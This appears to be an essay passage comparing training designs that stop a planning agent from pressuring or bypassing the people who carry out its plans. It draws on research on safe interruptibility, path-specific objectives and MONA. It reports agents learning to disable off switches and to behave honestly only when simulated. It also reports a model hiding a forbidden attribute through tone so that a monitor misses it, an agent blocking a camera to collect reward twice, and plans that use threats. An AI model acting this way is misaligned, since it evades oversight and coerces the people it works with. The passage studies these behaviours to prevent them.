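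With a *basic plan*, the administrator moving her company's records refuses to go on 20% of the time. When she does go on, she makes an error 20% of the time. The move is worth 100 if she completes it without error and nothing otherwise, so the basic plan is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64.

A *backup plan* adds a step in which she copies the records first. This step lowers the value of the result by 5, but an error then lowers it by only another 20. If she goes ahead, the result averages 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91. She still refuses 20% of the time, so the plan is worth 0.8 × 91 = 72.8. A *pressure plan* adds a warning to the basic plan that her manager will hear about any delay. Refusals fall to 2%, while errors are as frequent and as harmful as in the basic plan, so the pressure plan is worth 0.98 × 80 = 78.4. A planner rewarded for results would learn to include the warning and leave out the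 backup.

### Errors drawn without reading the plan

During training, the developer can replace the executor with a simulator that makes errors at random, much as the walker on the cliff edge stumbled. Nothing the planner writes can change whether an error occurs. In the administrator example, the simulator errs in 20% of runs and never refuses. The backup plan scores 91. The pressure plan scores 80, the same as the basic plan, so its warning adds nothing to the score.

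A frozen executor like EAGLET's does not have this effect, because it still reads the plan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows the difference. A language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and a decision was then made from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. In one version, a frozen model made the decisions, and the rewriting model was rewarded according to their outcomes. The rewriting model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it.

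Simulating errors at random also removes the reward for clear wording. Suppose a *clear plan* has the same steps as the basic plan, but its better wording cuts errors from 20% to 5%. In use it is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, more than the backup plan. But the simulator scores it at 80, well below the backup plan's 91. A developer could partly make up for this by having a separate editor put every plan into plain words before anyone receives it.

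The simulator can give harder steps a higher error rate, which rewards the planner for choosing easier ones. But a program then has to judge how hard each step is. If it judges from free text, the planner may learn to make hard steps sound easy. A fixed list of permitted actions, each with its own error rate, would avoid this.

The simulated errors may also differ from those of whoever carries out the plan. The chess engines fitted to one weak partner did worse than an ordinary engine when they played with another. It would also be a mistake to simulate refusals as another kind of error, because the planner would then gain by making plans that succeed despite them. A *contractor plan*, which has someone else finish the job with the same error rate whenever the administrator refuses, would score 80, compared with 64 for the basic plan.

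### Making refusal neutral

A developer may prefer to keep real executors, whose errors are more realistic, and stop their refusals from affecting the reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies a closely related problem, in which people sometimes interrupt an agent while it is learning.

In their example, a robot earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes in the warehouse. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone has to shut it down and bring it in. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, compared with 0.6 for a round of sorting. This gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, although its owners would still rather have the boxes carried in.

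Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, after repeated interruptions, it still learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property. Q-learning updates its estimate of each move using the value of the best next move, whichever move actually follows, so an imposed move does not change what the agent learns about the moves before it. The result holds only in the limit and requires the agent to keep trying every move in every situation. People therefore can't interrupt it every time from the start, though the probability of interruption may gradually approach 100%.

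Sarsa doesn't have the property, because its target includes any move an operator imposes. Suppose an agent can take a course that gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, or one that gives 1 at every step but passes through a state where an operator may force a move with no reward. If each step of delay halves a reward's value, the courses are worth 1.8 and 2 without interruptions. If the operator steps in at least half the time, the second course is worth no more than 1.75, and Sarsa learns to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change in Safe-Sarsa, which calculates its target from a move drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the move the operator imposed.

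The property that kept Sarsa away from the cliff also makes it sensitive to interruptions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested several learners on two small navigation tasks. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal, unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

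| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with a target that ignores imposed moves | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which keep whatever variations earn most | Yes | No |

No learner avoided drunken stumbles while still letting itself be stopped. One that counts every departure from its chosen actions in its values learns to avoid both, and one that ignores departures learns to avoid neither. So whatever teaches a planner to allow for errors will also teach it to get around refusals, unless the developer treats errors and refusals differently.

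Langlois and Everitt explain how a designer can reward tolerance of error without rewarding control. If the learner's records show the move it chose and treat the stumble as part of the environment, even Q-learning will learn to avoid the whisky, while its value estimates still leave out interruptions. A developer could likewise record the administrator's errors as part of the environment and her refusals as interruptions. To do this, the developer must know which departures were errors and which were refusals, and this is seldom clear from logs alone.

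In the example, neutrality means scoring each plan by what would have happened if the administrator had continued. The backup plan scores 91 and the clear plan scores 95. The pressure plan scores 80, the same as the basic plan. Unlike the random-error simulator, this method rewards clear wording.

Estimating what would have happened after a refusal is harder. Discarding the refused runs is risky because, as Orseau and Armstrong warn, removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. Suppose a plan would wipe the only copy of the records on one weekend in ten, and the administrator notices each time and refuses. If the developer discards those runs, the plan looks safe. A simulator could fill in the missing results, but only if it includes the danger the administrator saw.

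Neutrality also means that a plan everyone refuses can score as high as one everyone accepts. The planner will no longer learn from refusals, so the developer has to collect them separately and find out why people refused.

The proofs may also not cover language models, which developers often train with policy-search methods. These methods adjust an agent directly towards behaviour that scored well, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether they can easily be made safely interruptible. For such a planner, the developer would have to build neutrality into the reward itself, for example by crediting a refused plan with the result it was expected to have. Armstrong had earlier proposed compensating an agent for an interruption in a similar way.

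In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it act on a real task. Cheating on the real task earned 3 and honest work earned 2, but if the agent cheated in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a penalty of 3. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that worked honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality. Q-learning produced agents that cheated in both and were caught. Langlois and Everitt say the Q-learning failure is arguably preferable, despite the lower reward, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward.

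### Leaving out the path through the executor's choice

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes leaving part of an action's effect out of the score. The developer marks some part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify what it should be like and that deliberately changing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The developer then works out what state the delicate part would have been in under some default action, and scores the agent's action by what it would have achieved with that part held in that state.

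In the records example, the developer can treat the administrator's decision whether to go on as the delicate part, and the basic plan as the default. The administrator refuses 20% of the time under the basic plan, so the developer scores every plan as if she refused at that rate.

| Plan | Gain over the basic plan in actual results | Gain with refusals held at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | 72.8 − 64 = 8.8 | 72.8 − 64 = 8.8 |
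| Pressure | 78.4 − 64 = 14.4 | 64 − 64 = 0 |

The backup plan keeps all of its gain because none of it came from changing her decision, while the pressure plan loses all of its gain. The method works only if the value held fixed doesn't depend on the plan, even indirectly, which is true of a simulator with random errors but not of a frozen executor.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, a planner trained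 this way could adapt to a refusal that has already happened by writing a plan the executor will accept, without gaining anything from preventing refusals.

A system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. In a simulated recommendation service, users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. Three versions of the method slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some change. The method therefore provides safety only where harm is unlikely to happen by accident. A planner that picked up a bullying style from its earlier training might keep it, because the score wouldn't penalize it.

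The method also rewards plans for bypassing the executor's refusal. With refusals held at 20%, the contractor plan still scores 80, because it makes her decision irrelevant without changing it. The developer could fix this by scoring every plan as if she always continued, which is the same as making refusal neutral. But then a plan would get no credit for letting her stop halfway without losing any records.

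No trial can show what the administrator would have achieved with one plan while making the decisions she would have made with another. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that experiments alone can't identify such effects beyond a single time step, so a developer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Somebody also has to decide what counts as delicate. If the administrator's care is delicate as well as her willingness, a plan can't gain credit by frightening her with a threat into checking her work, but the clear plan loses its credit too and scores only 64.

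### Approval in advance

The developer can also stop using the executor's results as the reward and ask an overseer to judge each step beforehand. This is the method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

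reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

A planner that writes the whole plan at once takes a single step. The overseer would approve or disapprove of the plan, and what the executor later did with it would not affect the reward.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. On a programming task, the model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they were thorough. Ordinary training led it to write very simple tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, more thorough tests. On the loan task, the MONA-trained model also made the final decision itself, and its accuracy was about the highest possible without using nationality.

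In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the task once it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and earn the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original project's released data and from Heath's own small follow-up experiments, in which a trained program gave the approval.

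| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approver | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath attributes the last result to too little optimisation. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it reveals little about how a learned approver would do with full training. It does show that an agent can fail to cheat because it hardly does anything useful.

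Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards, but not its incentive to control the overseer's approval, for instance by making a human rater expect good results. Still, an overseer who isn't also the executor has nothing to fear from the warning about the manager when she reads it.

### Whether an approver can foresee errors

An approver who scores plans without using their results loses the information those results give about executors. If she assumes perfect execution, she scores the basic plan at 100 and the backup plan at 95, which trains the planner to leave out the backup. If she expects an error with probability x, she scores the basic plan at 100 × (1 − x) and the backup plan at 95 − 20x. The backup plan then scores higher when x is above 6.25%. The true rate is 20%, so she could underestimate it by two-thirds and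 still make the right choice.

Comparing the backup plan with the clear plan takes better foresight, because the clear plan is better only if its wording brings errors below 9%, and the approver would have to predict that from reading it. The evidence on such predictions is discouraging. Experts' scores for research ideas were only weakly related to the scores those ideas received after they were carried out, and a model's grades for household plans barely correlated with success.

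Someone judging a plan could use records of earlier work to look up how often administrators forget a folder instead of guessing, much as a doctor can look up typical-use failure rates for contraceptives. This seems compatible with MONA as long as the records come from other people's plans, which the planner in training can't affect.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also found that the approver's foresight need not be perfect. When they added noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, they could still get good behaviour by letting the agent count rewards a few steps ahead, though looking too far ahead brought the cheating back. They prove that approval based on perfect foresight leads to the best possible policy, and that approval based on the results an expert would expect if she carried on in her own way leads to a policy at least as good as hers. The second guarantee is a respectable minimum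 if the approver understands ordinary mistakes. Training on results might discover a way of tolerating errors that no approver could recognise as useful, but MONA probably would not. The researchers accepted this limitation for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, and in 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems.

The loan experiment with the frozen model tested whether letting the approver see how the plan turns out would improve her foresight, and the cheating returned. Better forecasts can also cause trouble. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues imagine an overseer who relies on a prediction market. The traders might notice a hidden hint about nationality, expect it to produce a high reward, and bid the approval up. Traders betting on the administrator's plans would correctly forecast 78.4 for the pressure plan and 72.8 for the backup plan. The approver therefore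 has to judge whether the plan is acceptable as well as whether it will succeed. She could safely look at simulations of the plan if their errors were random.

### The designs compared

The contractor plan and the clear plan help to show where the designs differ. The figures are comparable only within a row.

| What the planner's reward measures | Basic | Backup | Clear | Pressure | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
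| Actual results | 64 | 72.8 | 76 | 78.4 | 80 |
| Results with random errors and no refusals | 80 | 91 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Results as if she had not refused | 80 | 91 | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| Results with refusals held at 20% | 64 | 72.8 | 76 | 64 | 80 |
| Approval from someone who foresees errors and objects to threats and to bypassing her | 64 | 72.8 | 76 | Rejected | Rejected |

Each alternative to actual results puts the backup plan ahead of the pressure plan. Making refusal neutral also ranks the clear plan correctly and gives the contractor plan no advantage, so it seems the best of the automatic scores if the threat has no effect on errors. But if the threat frightened the administrator into checking everything, and errors fell to 4%, the pressure plan would score 96 under this method and come first again. Scoring with random errors would still give it 80.

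Random errors suit tasks where wording matters little and the developer has good records of what goes wrong, such as writing plans in fixed commands for a program. When people carry out the plan and wording matters a lot, it seems better to make refusals neutral and have an approver reject plans that threaten, mislead or bypass those people. The approver could ask whether they would agree to the plan if they understood it, which no automatic score measures.

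The approver might still miss pressure that is less obvious than a threat. In the loan experiment, the model learned from ordinary training to describe the same finances as sound or worrying depending on the applicant's nationality. A monitor checked the summaries for any mention of nationality, even implicit, and found almost nothing to penalise.
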